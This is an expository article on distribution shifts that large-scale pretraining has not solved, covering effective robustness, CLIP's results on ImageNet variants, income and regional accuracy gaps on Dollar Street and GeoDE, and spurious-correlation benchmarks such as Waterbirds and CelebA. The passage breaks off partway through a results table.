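# Distribution shifts that large-scale pretraining leaves largely unsolved

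## What distribution shift is and how robustness to it is measured

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it is used on. A tumour classifier trained on one hospital's tissue slides may do badly on another hospital's. Software that reads satellite photographs is trained on past images and has to work on next year's. The usual test of a model doesn't detect this problem, because researchers measure accuracy on a random part of the same data that they held back from training. Miller, Taori and colleagues point out in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) that a good score on this test shows only how well the model performs on new samples from exactly the same source.

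Foundation models, meaning large models that developers pretrain on broad data and then adapt to many tasks, are far more robust than older models to some distribution shifts, but a large gap remains on others. Telling these shifts apart requires terms for kinds of shift and a measure that separates robustness from higher accuracy overall.

### Kinds of shift

Each example has an input x, such as a photograph or a patient's record, and a correct label y, such as the name of the object or the diagnosis. The data follow a joint probability distribution p(x, y), and a distribution shift is a difference between this distribution in training and in use. The joint distribution can be factored as p(x)p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability of a label given the input, or as p(y)p(x|y), where p(x|y) is the probability of an input given its label. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*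 (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) classifies shifts by which of these factors changes.

In covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. A phone app trained to identify trees from summer photographs faces this shift in November, when the leaves are brown or gone. The photographs look different, but the correct label for a photograph of an oak is still "oak".

Label shift changes p(y), the rate at which each class occurs, but not p(x|y). For example, flu has the same symptoms in January as in July but is much more common in January. Suppose that 80% of flu patients and 20% of patients with a cold run a high fever. If half of a clinic's patients have flu and half have colds, a feverish patient has flu with probability 0.8. If only one in ten has flu and the rest have colds, that probability falls to about 0.31, even though neither illness has changed. Label shift therefore changes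 p(y|x) whenever the input leaves some doubt about the class, but only through the base rates, so anyone who knows the new rates can correct for it with a formula.

Concept shift is a change in the relationship between input and label. Yang and colleagues give the example of asking a model whose training ended before 2023, "Which team does Messi play for?" The model may well favour Paris Saint-Germain over Inter Miami. The question is the same, but the correct answer has changed, and no amount of text from before the transfer could supply the new one.

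Subpopulation shift is a change in how common different groups are in the data. If the data is a mixture of groups, p(x, y) = Σ π_g p_g(x, y), where π_g is the share of group g and p_g is the distribution of that group's data, then the shares π_g change while each p_g stays the same. For example, a voice assistant trained on recordings of adults (95%) and children (5%) might be deployed in a primary school, where children sound the same as in training but make up far more of the speakers. In the extreme case, a group has a share of zero in training. Performing well on such a group is called attribute generalization.

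Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, draw a further distinction that applies to all of these shifts. They call a shift in-support if any input that might appear in use could reasonably have appeared in training. For example, suppose a classifier has to tell cats from dogs. In its training photographs, 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, and in use the proportions reverse. Every combination of animal and setting occurred in training, so the shift is in-support, but a model that relied on the setting will still fail. The setting is spuriously correlated with the label, meaning that it predicts the label in training but not in use.

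An out-of-support shift involves inputs that the training data could not have contained, as when a classifier trained only on daytime photographs is given nighttime ones. Real datasets rarely contain only in-support or only out-of-support inputs. For a classifier trained on photographs, most of a collection of sketches would be out of support, but a few sketches would pass for photographs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues argue that pretraining helps mainly with out-of-support shifts.

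### Pretraining, and what can be done with a pretrained model

The baseline for what follows is standard training, or empirical risk minimization, which starts a network from random values and adjusts it to make its average error on labelled examples as low as possible. For image recognition, the examples usually come from ImageNet, whose standard training set holds 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Pretraining adds an earlier stage, in which the network learns from a much larger and more varied collection, the pretraining data, before it learns from the smaller fine-tuning data that define the task.

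CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, did the most to raise hopes for this recipe. It consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for a piece of text. According to OpenAI's announcement, *CLIP*, the model is given an image and has to predict which of 32,768 randomly sampled text snippets accompanied it on the internet. Training makes the numbers for an image and its own text more similar and those for mismatched pairs less similar, so the method is called contrastive training. The images don't need manual labels because they already come with text, whereas the full version of ImageNet took more than 25,000 workers to annotate its 14 million images.

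CLIP can sort images into categories described in words, with no further training, which is called zero-shot use. To separate dogs from cats, a user supplies the phrases "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and the model picks whichever phrase lies closer to the image. In effect, the text network produces the last step of the classifier, and it can do this for any list of category names.

Two other ways of using a pretrained model need fine-tuning data. Most image networks compute features and pass them to a final layer that turns them into labels. In last-layer retraining, also called a linear probe, developers train only that layer and freeze the rest of the network. In full fine-tuning, they continue training the whole network.

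Full fine-tuning typically gives the best accuracy on data that resemble the fine-tuning data, according to Cohen-Wang and colleagues, but adapting a model can leave its robustness unchanged or reduce it. When OpenAI retrained CLIP's last layer on ImageNet, accuracy on the ImageNet test set rose by almost 10%, but average accuracy on seven other test sets meant to measure robustness did not rise. OpenAI compared training on a benchmark to studying for an exam using only past years' papers. For full fine-tuning, *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) found that training on ImageNet reduces the robustness of zero-shot CLIP models but does not eliminate it. A claim that "CLIP is robust" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies whether the model is used zero-shot, with a retrained last layer, or after full fine-tuning.

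### Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy is the share of test examples a model gets right. Suppose the voice assistant understands 97% of adults' requests and 40% of children's. It scores 94% on a test set with the original 95-to-5 mix, but 43% in the school, where the mix is reversed. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the groups, here 40%, and does not depend on the mix. Average accuracy cannot fall below it under any subpopulation shift among those groups.

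The measure's weakness is that someone has to define the groups first, so it can miss people on whom the model fails badly if no label in the test set identifies them. Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, call average accuracy a blind spot for this reason and use datasets that record where each photograph came from.

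WILDS, a widely used benchmark, collects datasets in which the shift comes from a real application rather than from artificially distorted images. Its iWildCam dataset tests a model on photographs from wildlife cameras at new locations. FMoW tests a model on satellite images taken years after the training images, and scores it by its accuracy in the region of the world where it is least accurate. Camelyon17 tests whether a model can detect tumour in patches of tissue from a hospital that supplied no training data.

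### Accuracy on the line

If one model scores higher than another on shifted data, it may be more robust, or it may just be more accurate in general. Older theory did little to distinguish these cases. It bounded the gap between a model's accuracy on ordinary and shifted data by some distance d between the two distributions, |acc − acc′| ≤ d, but did not predict where within that bound the model would fall.

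Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on ordinary data against its accuracy on shifted data. On many shifts the points fall almost exactly on a straight line, a pattern called accuracy on the line. The line appears after both axes are rescaled with the probit function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. For ImageNet and its re-collected test set ImageNet-V2, the line accounts for 99.6% of the variation among 219 models; for FMoW it accounts for 98.4% among 162. In the cases where Miller and colleagues tested each change separately, changing model size, training longer or adding data from the same source moved models along the same line.

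A toy model in the same paper suggests why. Take two classes whose inputs form round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, centred on opposite points. Now let the shift multiply the distance of the centres from the origin by α, multiply the spread of the clouds by γ, and also push the centres in some random direction. For any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction,

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy),

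with an error that shrinks as 1/√d. The random push hardly matters because, in a space of very many dimensions, a random direction is almost always close to perpendicular to the one the classifier relies on. Pretraining can break the assumption. If the pretraining data hold information about the direction of the shift, the model is no longer ignorant of it and may rise above the line.

With α/γ = 0.7, a ratio the paper uses in a simulation, a model with 80% ordinary accuracy should get about 72.2% on the shifted data, and a model with 90% should get about 81.5%. These figures are the baseline for effective robustness, which Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined as

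ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Here acc₁ and acc₂ are the ordinary and the shifted accuracy of model f, and β(acc₁) is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts. The paper compares one model that scores 80% on the ordinary data and 75% on the shifted data with another that scores 90% and 76%. The second model does better on the shifted data, but it is 5.5 points below the toy line's prediction, while the first is 2.8 points above.

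Effective robustness can mislead on its own, because a technique can raise a model above the line while lowering its accuracy on both the standard and the shifted data. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a technique produces. For example, networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes designed to fool a model, had an average effective robustness of 6.7% on one set of video frames. For one common type of network, relative robustness on the same frames averaged −8.5%, so the training reduced accuracy on those frames even though the shift caused a smaller drop than expected.

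The line also has exceptions. On Camelyon17, models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new hospital. When Miller and colleagues added plain Gaussian noise to a set of small photographs, the line accounted for only 44% of the variation, compared with 93% when the noise had the same statistical structure as the photographs. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data together with irrelevant features can make the relation negative, so that models with better ordinary accuracy do worse on shifted data. Effective robustness has no clear meaning without a line to serve as its baseline. Cohen-Wang and colleagues, for example, study only shifts where the line holds, and studies designed this way don't cover erratic cases such as Camelyon17.

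### Why scale looked like the answer

In 2020, Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Of these models, 86 used a technique intended to improve robustness, but most of the techniques gave no robustness to shifts that arise naturally in image collections. Only training on larger and more diverse datasets helped on several such shifts. Even then, the best gains in effective robustness on re-collected or differently collected test sets were around one or two points, and one model trained on 300 million images had slightly negative effective robustness. Taori and colleagues expected diminishing returns from more data and called for new algorithms.

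OpenAI's *CLIP* paper compares its model with a ResNet-101, a standard network trained on ImageNet. Both score 76.2% on the ordinary ImageNet test set, but CLIP does so zero-shot, meaning without training on any of ImageNet's labelled examples. The paper then compares the two models on variants of ImageNet.

| Test set | What it contains | ResNet-101 | CLIP, zero-shot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
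| ImageNet-V2 | a fresh test set collected by the original recipe | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-R | paintings, cartoons, sculptures | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 |
| ObjectNet | objects in varied poses and scenes | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 |
| ImageNet Sketch | drawings | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 |
| ImageNet-A | photographs an older network got wrong | 2.7% | 77.1% | 74.4 |

The two models have the same ordinary accuracy, so the last column approximates effective robustness, provided the ResNet-101 sits on the line. Its values are far larger than the one or two points of the year before. The ImageNet-A value should be discounted somewhat, because that set contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. A ResNet-101 is a version of the same network with about twice as many layers, so its 2.7% is partly a result of how the photographs were selected. No such selection explains the results on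 the drawings or ObjectNet.

The next question was what had made CLIP more robust. Language was one candidate, since captions give more information about a picture than a category name does. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tested this by training CLIP-style models on ImageNet photographs with captions, and ordinary classifiers on the same photographs. The two kinds of model followed roughly the same line, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's model. That left the pretraining data as the likely cause. Internet data were plentiful and models were growing, so people inferred that if variety had closed most of the gap on sketches, more variety might close the rest. By 2023 Richards and colleagues described the standard ImageNet variants as close to saturated.

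There was evidence against this from the start. OpenAI itself reported that zero-shot CLIP read handwritten digits with 88% accuracy, compared with 99.75% for people, and attributed this to poor generalization to images that its pretraining data did not cover. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP had an advantage over ordinary ImageNet models on natural shifts, but generally not on the other kinds of test in its benchmark.

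ImageNet-V2, in the top row of the table, is the variant that looks most like ImageNet. People classify the two sets about equally well, but models lose accuracy on ImageNet-V2, and CLIP's gain was smallest there. In the 2024 comparison, CLIP models improved relative robustness on every natural shift covered except this one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested a wider range of pretrained models, 55 in all, from a public library. The models had already been fine-tuned on ImageNet, and the largest had a billion parameters and was pretrained on two billion image–text pairs. Some of the 55 showed substantial effective robustness on sketches, but the highest value on ImageNet-V2 was 1.80%.

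## Household objects across incomes and regions: Dollar Street and GeoDE

The ImageNet variants on which CLIP did well test changes that researchers chose in advance, such as replacing photographs with drawings. Dollar Street and GeoDE contain photographs from many countries and reflect differences in how people live. Foundation models have improved much more slowly on these datasets than on the ImageNet variants. They still recognize objects from poor homes less often than objects from rich ones, and objects from Africa less often than objects from Europe.

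### The two datasets

Dollar Street contains 38,479 photographs of household objects, such as beds, stoves and toothbrushes. Each photograph is labelled with the object's name, the country and the household's monthly income. Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Culture Affordance Atlas*, report incomes between about $27 and $19,671, adjusted for local prices. They count 63 countries, as do Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *No Filter*, but Richards and colleagues count 54. The higher figure is probably right, because Nwatu and colleagues also report the number of photographs per country, from 45 for Canada to 4,704 for India.

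GeoDE holds 61,940 photographs in 40 classes, including stoves, chairs, dogs and road signs. Its makers crowd-sourced them in six regions (Africa, the Americas, Europe, and West, East and Southeast Asia) and checked them by hand. They sorted the photographs by region, not by income.

Region and income are hard to separate on Dollar Street. Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023) tallied its photographs by region and income in *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*. Of 3,864 photographs from Africa, 2,141 came from low-income homes and only 280 from high-income homes. Of 2,898 from Europe, none came from low-income homes and about half came from high-income homes. An accuracy gap between Europe and Africa on this dataset is therefore in large part a gap between richer and poorer homes. Asia supplied more than half of the photographs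 in the tally, so average accuracy on Dollar Street is a poor measure of accuracy in Africa or Europe.

Much of the work on these datasets builds on *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019), by Terrance DeVries and colleagues. Richards and colleagues cite it for differences in accuracy of up to 20% between regions. DeVries and colleagues proposed that objects and their surroundings vary drastically between regions, so a recognition system may have to handle shapes or lighting that were rare in its training data. They also examined the role of researchers' use of English to collect images.

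### How large the gap is

Gustafson and colleagues tested a version of CLIP zero-shot on Dollar Street, giving it the class names and counting an answer as correct if the right class was among its top five predictions. This top-5 accuracy fell by 25.7% from high-income to low-income homes. Most other models lost a comparable amount, regardless of network type or whether their pretraining data had labels. The largest pretraining dataset held a billion images.

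Richards and colleagues compared regions instead. For each of 98 models they computed

Δ = max |Pᵢ − Pⱼ|,

where Pᵢ is accuracy in region i and only the model's single best guess counts. The best and worst regions were Europe and Africa. ResNets had an average gap of 14.5 points on Dollar Street and 5.0 on GeoDE. The best CLIP model had a gap of 17.0 points on Dollar Street and 6.5 on GeoDE.

GeoDE is much easier than Dollar Street. Pouget and colleagues trained several CLIP-style models, all of which scored about 92% zero-shot on GeoDE and between 48% and 50% on Dollar Street. Accuracy that high on GeoDE leaves little room for a large gap between regions.

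Average accuracy also rose slowly. Richards and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy on a test set against its accuracy on ImageNet and used the slope of the fitted line as the rate of progress. On Dollar Street the slope was 0.53, so a one-point gain on ImageNet went with a gain of about half a point on Dollar Street. The slope averaged 1.44 on ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, which is 2.7 times as steep. The paper's headline figure, which also covers GeoDE, is "up to 2.5x". Across the range of models, accuracy rose by 62.8 points on those three variants, 33.5 points on GeoDE and 18.9 points on Dollar Street.

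### Whether better models narrow it

Richards and colleagues found that the accuracy gap between European and African photographs in Dollar Street more than tripled from the weakest models in their collection to the best. Accuracy on the European photographs rose at almost twice the rate. On GeoDE the regions improved at similar rates, and a model's ImageNet accuracy did not predict the size of its gap.

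The tripling can mislead, because a model that recognizes almost nothing can't have a large gap. If a weak model recognizes 15% of the objects in European photographs and 10% in African ones, and a strong model recognizes 75% and 60%, the absolute gap triples from 5 points to 15, but accuracy on African photographs rises from two-thirds of the European figure to four-fifths. The comparison between ResNets and the best CLIP model doesn't start from such low accuracy, and the gap grows much less, from 14.5 points to 17.0. So the evidence that progress has not closed the absolute gap is stronger than the evidence that better models are becoming less fair.

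*STAMP*, a September 2026 preprint by Mahbub and Biswas, scores a model by how similar its outputs are for two photographs of the same ImageNet class, compared with two photographs of different classes. The score needs no data from the new setting, and it ranks 27 ImageNet classifiers in almost the same order as their accuracy on Dollar Street does (rank correlation 0.94). Models with higher scores had larger absolute gaps between incomes (correlation 0.75). The correlation with the relative gap was −0.38, which Mahbub and Biswas report as not significant. With 27 models, that value falls just short of the usual threshold, so it is weak evidence that the relative gap narrows as scores rise and no evidence that it widens.

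The study provides only weak evidence on this point. Its Dollar Street test set has 1,600 images, and if those were split evenly between two income groups, each accuracy figure would have a standard error of up to 1.8 percentage points. Its 27 models are also conventional classifiers with ImageNet's class list, not CLIP-type models used zero-shot.

The newest figures for large pretrained models are for DINOv3, which Meta released in 2025 with a version that has seven billion parameters. It belongs to a family of models that learn from images without labels or captions. Its predecessor, DINOv2, had the smallest GeoDE gap of all the models that Richards and colleagues tested, 2.5 points with only 86 million parameters, but its Dollar Street gap was still large. DINOv3 scored 23% lower in the low-income bucket than in the high-income one. Its Europe–Africa gap was just over 14%, a modest improvement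 on DINOv2's gap of over 17% under the same test.

These percentages are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. The 25.7% for CLIP is a top-5 figure on the photographs whose classes overlap with a large version of ImageNet. The 17.0 points for the best CLIP model are a top-1 figure and compare regions rather than incomes. Pouget and colleagues use a different selection of 21,536 photographs and divide incomes more finely. The difference between 25.7% and 23% might reflect any of these choices.

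None of these studies measures the accuracy of multimodal language models, which take in images and text and answer in text. Pouget and colleagues recommend extending their analysis to such models. The results above therefore don't show how large the gap is in the systems most people now use to ask what is in a photograph.

### What differs in the photographs

Gustafson and colleagues had annotators compare about 14,000 Dollar Street photographs with three typical images of the same class, usually the ones that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly with the most confidence. For each photograph, the annotators marked which of 16 factors, such as pose, colour, texture or lighting, set it apart from the typical images. They chose 3.2 factors per photograph on average.

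Most factors were about equally common at all incomes. The exception was texture, which annotators marked in 10.2% of low-income photographs and 2.0% of high-income ones. Classes such as pens and phones hardly varied with income, while roofs, ceilings and floors varied a great deal. The drop in accuracy was three times as large in the quarter of classes that differed most between incomes as in the quarter that differed least.

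To link factors to errors, the paper uses an error ratio,

(P(factor | error) − P(factor)) / P(factor),

which is zero if a factor is as common among the misclassified photographs as among all of them, and 1 if it is twice as common. For CLIP on low-income photographs, the ratio was 1.7 for texture, 1.2 for occlusion (something hides part of the object) and 0.9 for darker lighting. On high-income photographs the main factor was that the object appeared small, with a ratio of 2.8, and texture was not among the top five.

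These ratios show which photographs CLIP gets wrong, but not why. A network also chose the "typical" images, so a factor marks how a photograph differs from images that a model trained on ImageNet already found easy. Texture can explain only part of the problem. If the ratio of 1.7 is relative to the 10.2% of low-income photographs with a texture mark, then about 28% of CLIP's errors on low-income photographs carry that mark.

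A ResNet-50 trained to rely less on texture reached 29.3% top-5 accuracy on low-income photographs marked for texture, compared with 25.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. But when Richards and colleagues tested this kind of training on whole regions, the gap between regions on Dollar Street was slightly larger with it, at 16.2 points compared with 15.2. Of the four other training techniques they tried, all of which help on ImageNet variants, only AugMix reduced the gap on both datasets, by 0.9 points on Dollar Street and 1.9 on GeoDE. AugMix trains on distorted mixtures of each image.

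Gustafson and colleagues found little support for two simpler explanations. A photograph's resolution had almost no correlation with whether models recognized it, and the number of training images for a class in the larger version of ImageNet correlated only weakly with accuracy on that class (below 0.25). However, the second test counted stove images, for example, without measuring how many showed charcoal stoves.

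### How much of the gap lies in the labels

Some of the errors may come from the test rather than the model. The problem is clearest for conventional classifiers, which can answer only with one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. To score them on Dollar Street, researchers need a table that matches each Dollar Street class to an ImageNet category, and the table that Richards and colleagues print contains some odd pairs. A photograph of a ceiling counts as correct only if the model answers "tile roof". The required answer for toys is "toyshop", and for books it is "bookcase". For medication it is "medicine cabinet", so a classifier shown a packet of pills is marked wrong unless it guesses the cabinet.

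The mapping from ImageNet categories to GeoDE labels is looser than the one for Dollar Street. It accepts eight ImageNet categories for a bag and more than twenty breeds for a dog. This may partly explain why conventional classifiers score so much higher on GeoDE, and the stricter mapping may account for some of the slow progress on Dollar Street.

Translating class names can't explain the gap in CLIP, however. Richards and colleagues tested CLIP models zero-shot with Dollar Street's own class names, so no translation was involved, and the best model still had a 17-point gap between Europe and Africa.

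Household members supplied the Dollar Street labels, and people in different places might use the same word differently. Gustafson and colleagues tested this by having an international group judge the 2,476 photographs whose labels their original annotators had disputed. Those original annotators came from Southeast Asia and had disputed the labels of 18.1% of the photographs they saw. In the international group, annotators from the region where a photograph was taken rejected its label 49.1% of the time, and annotators from elsewhere 46.8% of the time. Gustafson and colleagues concluded that regional differences in how people understand the labels are not a major source of variation.

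The test covered only photographs that the first group had already disputed, so it could not detect labels that people in Southeast Asia accept but people in Africa would reject. More importantly, agreement between insiders and outsiders doesn't make a label accurate, and here both groups rejected nearly half of the labels. Among the disputed photographs, the highest rejection rates were for toilet paper (88.4%), refrigerators (83.5%) and toothbrushes (79.3%). Toilet paper, sofas, showers and kitchen sinks are among both the ten most disputed classes and the classes on which CLIP did worst in low-income homes.

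One explanation, from Nwatu and colleagues, is that Dollar Street often labels an object by its household role, using the name of the object that plays that role in a rich country. The label "refrigerator" covers clay pots and cooler boxes, and "bed" may include a straw mat. One photograph from a home in Malawi with an income of $84 a month is labeled "toothpaste" but shows charcoal, which people there use to clean their teeth. A model that doesn't call the charcoal toothpaste is marked wrong, even if it correctly recognizes the charcoal.

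To measure how common this is, Nwatu and colleagues used language models to name the object in each photograph and corrected 1,458 of the names by hand. GPT-4o then compared these names with the original labels and found a mismatch in 38.25% of cases on average. This figure is an estimate because it depends on a language model's judgement.

They then replaced the class names given to CLIP with descriptions of what the objects are for. "Bed", for example, became an object that provides a place to sleep. For each class they retrieved as many photographs as the class contained, choosing those whose CLIP features lay closest to the text, and measured recall, the share of retrieved photographs that were correct. With descriptions of function, the difference in recall between the richer and the poorer half of homes shrank by a median of 6 percentage points. In SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same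 type, it shrank by 11 points.

Prompts that described objects only by function narrowed the gap between rich and poor homes but lowered recall overall. For example, the prompt "an object that cleans dishes and utensils" retrieved photographs of utensils. Some of the narrowing may therefore come from worse results for rich homes rather than better results for poor ones. Combining name and function mostly avoids this problem. With a phrase such as "a dishwasher that cleans dishes and utensils", recall rose markedly for poorer homes and fell slightly for richer ones. The similarity between photograph and text, which rises with income when CLIP receives only the class name, no longer depended on income.

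The labels explain part of the gap, and how much of it counts as a failure depends on the use. An aid worker searching photographs for every place to sleep needs a model that includes straw mats, while "straw mat" is the better answer for a shop listing its stock. The distribution shift combines covariate shift, where a bed only looks different, with something closer to concept shift, where the people who named the objects meant something different by "bed".

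### The last layer and the pretraining data

Richards and colleagues also ran an experiment that helps locate the fault inside the model. They took a vision transformer, a common type of image network, pretrained on ImageNet and retrained its last layer on part of Dollar Street. Researchers had already proposed last-layer retraining as a remedy for spurious correlations.

| | Dollar Street, before | Dollar Street, after | GeoDE, before | GeoDE, after |
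|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 23.5% | 76.8% | 65.4% | 77.0% |
| Largest gap between regions | 17.1 points | 5.5 points | 4.9 points | 1.6 points |

Retraining only the final layer left the network's features unchanged. If those features had not distinguished a charcoal stove from a cooking pot, no new final layer could have separated the two objects. The large improvement therefore implies that the features already contained most of the information needed to recognize objects from every region, and that much of the error came from how the original final layer turned features into labels.

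The 53-point rise on Dollar Street overstates the geographic improvement, though. The new layer learned Dollar Street's own classes, so they no longer had to be mapped to ImageNet categories, and the model learned which objects the dataset labels "refrigerator". Much of the gain would probably have appeared even if every photograph had come from Europe. The GeoDE columns are better evidence about geography because the new layer had seen no GeoDE photographs. The gap there also shrank by about two-thirds, but that test covered only the 20 GeoDE classes that overlap with ImageNet classes used for Dollar Street.

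The remaining 5.5 points on Dollar Street could come from the features, or from the small number of African photographs available for retraining. Retraining also requires collecting labelled photographs from the homes where the model will be used, which large-scale pretraining was supposed to make unnecessary.

Pouget and colleagues showed that pretraining data also matter by training SigLIP models, which work like CLIP but use a different loss function, on three versions of one web collection. The first kept only image–text pairs with English text, as developers of models like CLIP usually do. The second kept pairs in all languages. The third had the same images as the second, but with all non-English text machine-translated into English, so that comparing it with the first shows the effect of the wider range of images without differences in language ability affecting the result. Each model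 processed 10 billion pairs in training, and the researchers trained three models per version to separate real differences from chance.

On Dollar Street, the English-only model recognized 29.9% of objects from homes with incomes below $200 a month and 62.4% from homes in the highest income group. With the translated global data, this gap narrowed from 32.5 points to 27.4. Accuracy rose on images from Africa and South America and fell slightly on those from North America and Europe. Average accuracy rose only from 48.5% to 50.0%, so it reflects little of the change within these groups.

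The filter also affected the features. Pouget and colleagues trained a simple classifier on frozen image features to guess the country where a GeoDE photograph was taken, with 25 examples per country. It was right 23.2% of the time with features from the English-only model and 36.5% with features from the model trained on translated global data. Guessing a country is a different task from recognizing a stove, but the result is a reason to be less optimistic than the last-layer experiment suggested. Retraining the last layer can only use information already in the features, and the English-only model's features contained less of it.

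Wider data still closed only about a sixth of the income gap. One likely reason is that an unfiltered web collection represents the world's homes poorly. Nwatu and colleagues point out that web scraping reproduces the internet's bias towards wealthy Western content. They searched the class lists of seven well-known image datasets for the 100 objects that appeared least often in their re-annotated Dollar Street photographs, such as the calabash. ImageNet covered 8 of the 100 and GeoDE none, and 34 were missing from all seven.

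Developers who choose training data by ImageNet score have a reason to keep the English filter, even though it lowers accuracy on images from poor homes. In the experiments of Pouget and colleagues, English-only data raised zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 68.2% to 70.4%. A model pretrained on the global data and then fine-tuned briefly on English pairs matched the English-only model on ImageNet and was better at recognizing landmarks around the world. Training on English first and global data afterwards gave a worse trade-off between the two tests.

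## Spurious correlations: Waterbirds, CelebA and animals on unusual backgrounds

Spurious correlations make models fail on inputs that look entirely familiar, unlike many of the objects in Dollar Street, and the shift is typically in-support. On the standard benchmarks, a few hundred well-chosen examples close most of the resulting accuracy gap. Larger pretraining sets have closed less of it, and they contain spurious correlations of their own.

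### Waterbirds and CelebA

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The model has to classify each bird as a waterbird (seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards) or a landbird (all other species). The backgrounds show either water (oceans and lakes) or land (bamboo and broadleaf forests). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds appear on land.

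| Training images | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

These sizes come from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022), which assigns them to the groups in the wrong order. Sagawa and colleagues confirm that waterbirds on land are the smallest group. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) lists 3,486 and 1,069 for the two large groups, but the shares are still 95%.

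A classifier that uses only the background, and predicts "waterbird" whenever there is water, gets 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right (95.0%). The other 240 images make up two of the four groups, and its accuracy on both is 0%. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so there are enough images of the rare groups to measure accuracy on them. Sagawa and colleagues calculate average accuracy by weighting the four group accuracies by the groups' shares of the training set.

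CelebA is a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces, and the task is to tell whether a person has blond hair. The counts in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* imply that 24% of the women in the training set are blond (22,880 of 94,509) but only 2% of the men (1,387 of 68,261). Unlike the background in Waterbirds, gender alone can't predict the label better than answering "not blond" for everyone, which scores 85%, because most women aren't blond either. Gender still helps in doubtful cases, since 94% of the blond people are women. Blond men make up 0.9% of the training images, so a model that got every one of them wrong would lose less than a percentage point of average accuracy.

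Sagawa and colleagues used standard training to fine-tune a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Its average accuracy was 97.3% on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0% and 41.1%, respectively. It classified at least 99.9% of the training images in every group correctly, so it had fitted the rare examples without learning a rule that carried over to new ones.

The baseline's score varies widely between papers, though. On Waterbirds, the same type of network had a worst-group accuracy of 6.7% when Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after one pass through the data, and 74.9% in the experiments of Kirichenko and colleagues. Its average accuracy was above 93% both times. A new method can therefore look very good or only fairly good depending on how carefully its developers tuned the baseline.

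### Training for the worst group

Standard training minimizes the average loss, where the loss is a numerical penalty for wrong or hesitant answers. The 56 waterbirds on land contribute about 1.2% of that average. Sagawa and colleagues instead minimized the loss on whichever group currently has the highest, a method called Group DRO (for distributionally robust optimization):

θ̂ = argmin_θ max_g E_g[ℓ(θ; x, y)].

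Here θ is the network's parameters, ℓ is the loss, and E_g is the average over the training examples in group g. As with worst-group accuracy, if the loss on the worst group is low, the average loss stays low under any subpopulation shift among the groups, provided that the low worst-group loss carries over from training data to new data.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it takes an example, raises the weight of that example's group by a factor that grows with the loss, and then updates the network in proportion to the new weight, so groups on which the network does badly have more influence on training. Sagawa and colleagues report that this takes less than 5% longer than standard training.

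The new objective did little on its own, because a large network can push the loss to nearly zero on every training example, which makes the average loss and the worst group's loss nearly equal. With the usual settings, Group DRO scored 41.1% on the worst group of CelebA, the same as standard training. It worked only when Sagawa and colleagues also kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly, either by stopping training early or by penalizing large parameter values much more strongly than usual. With the strong penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 84.6% for Group DRO and 21.3% for standard training, and on CelebA it was 86.7% and 37.8%. Small groups still overfitted more than large ones, so the researchers added a term C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the size of the group and C is a constant chosen by experiment. This raised Group DRO's worst-group accuracy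 on Waterbirds to 90.5%.

Group DRO requires someone to know in advance which attribute misleads the model and to label it for every training image. It can still work when the labels are somewhat wrong. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender in CelebA with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses and smiling, worst-group accuracy was still 78.9%.

### Retraining the last layer

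Kirichenko and colleagues found a remedy that needs less computation, Deep Feature Reweighting. They train a network in the standard way on all the biased data, then retrain its last layer on a small held-out set with equally many images from each group. To balance this set, they keep every image from the smallest group and draw the same number from each of the others. CelebA's validation data contain 182 photographs of blond men, the smallest of its four groups, so a balanced set has 4 × 182 = 728 photographs.

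| | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training (Sagawa and colleagues, best settings) | 97.0% | 63.7% | 94.9% | 47.8% |
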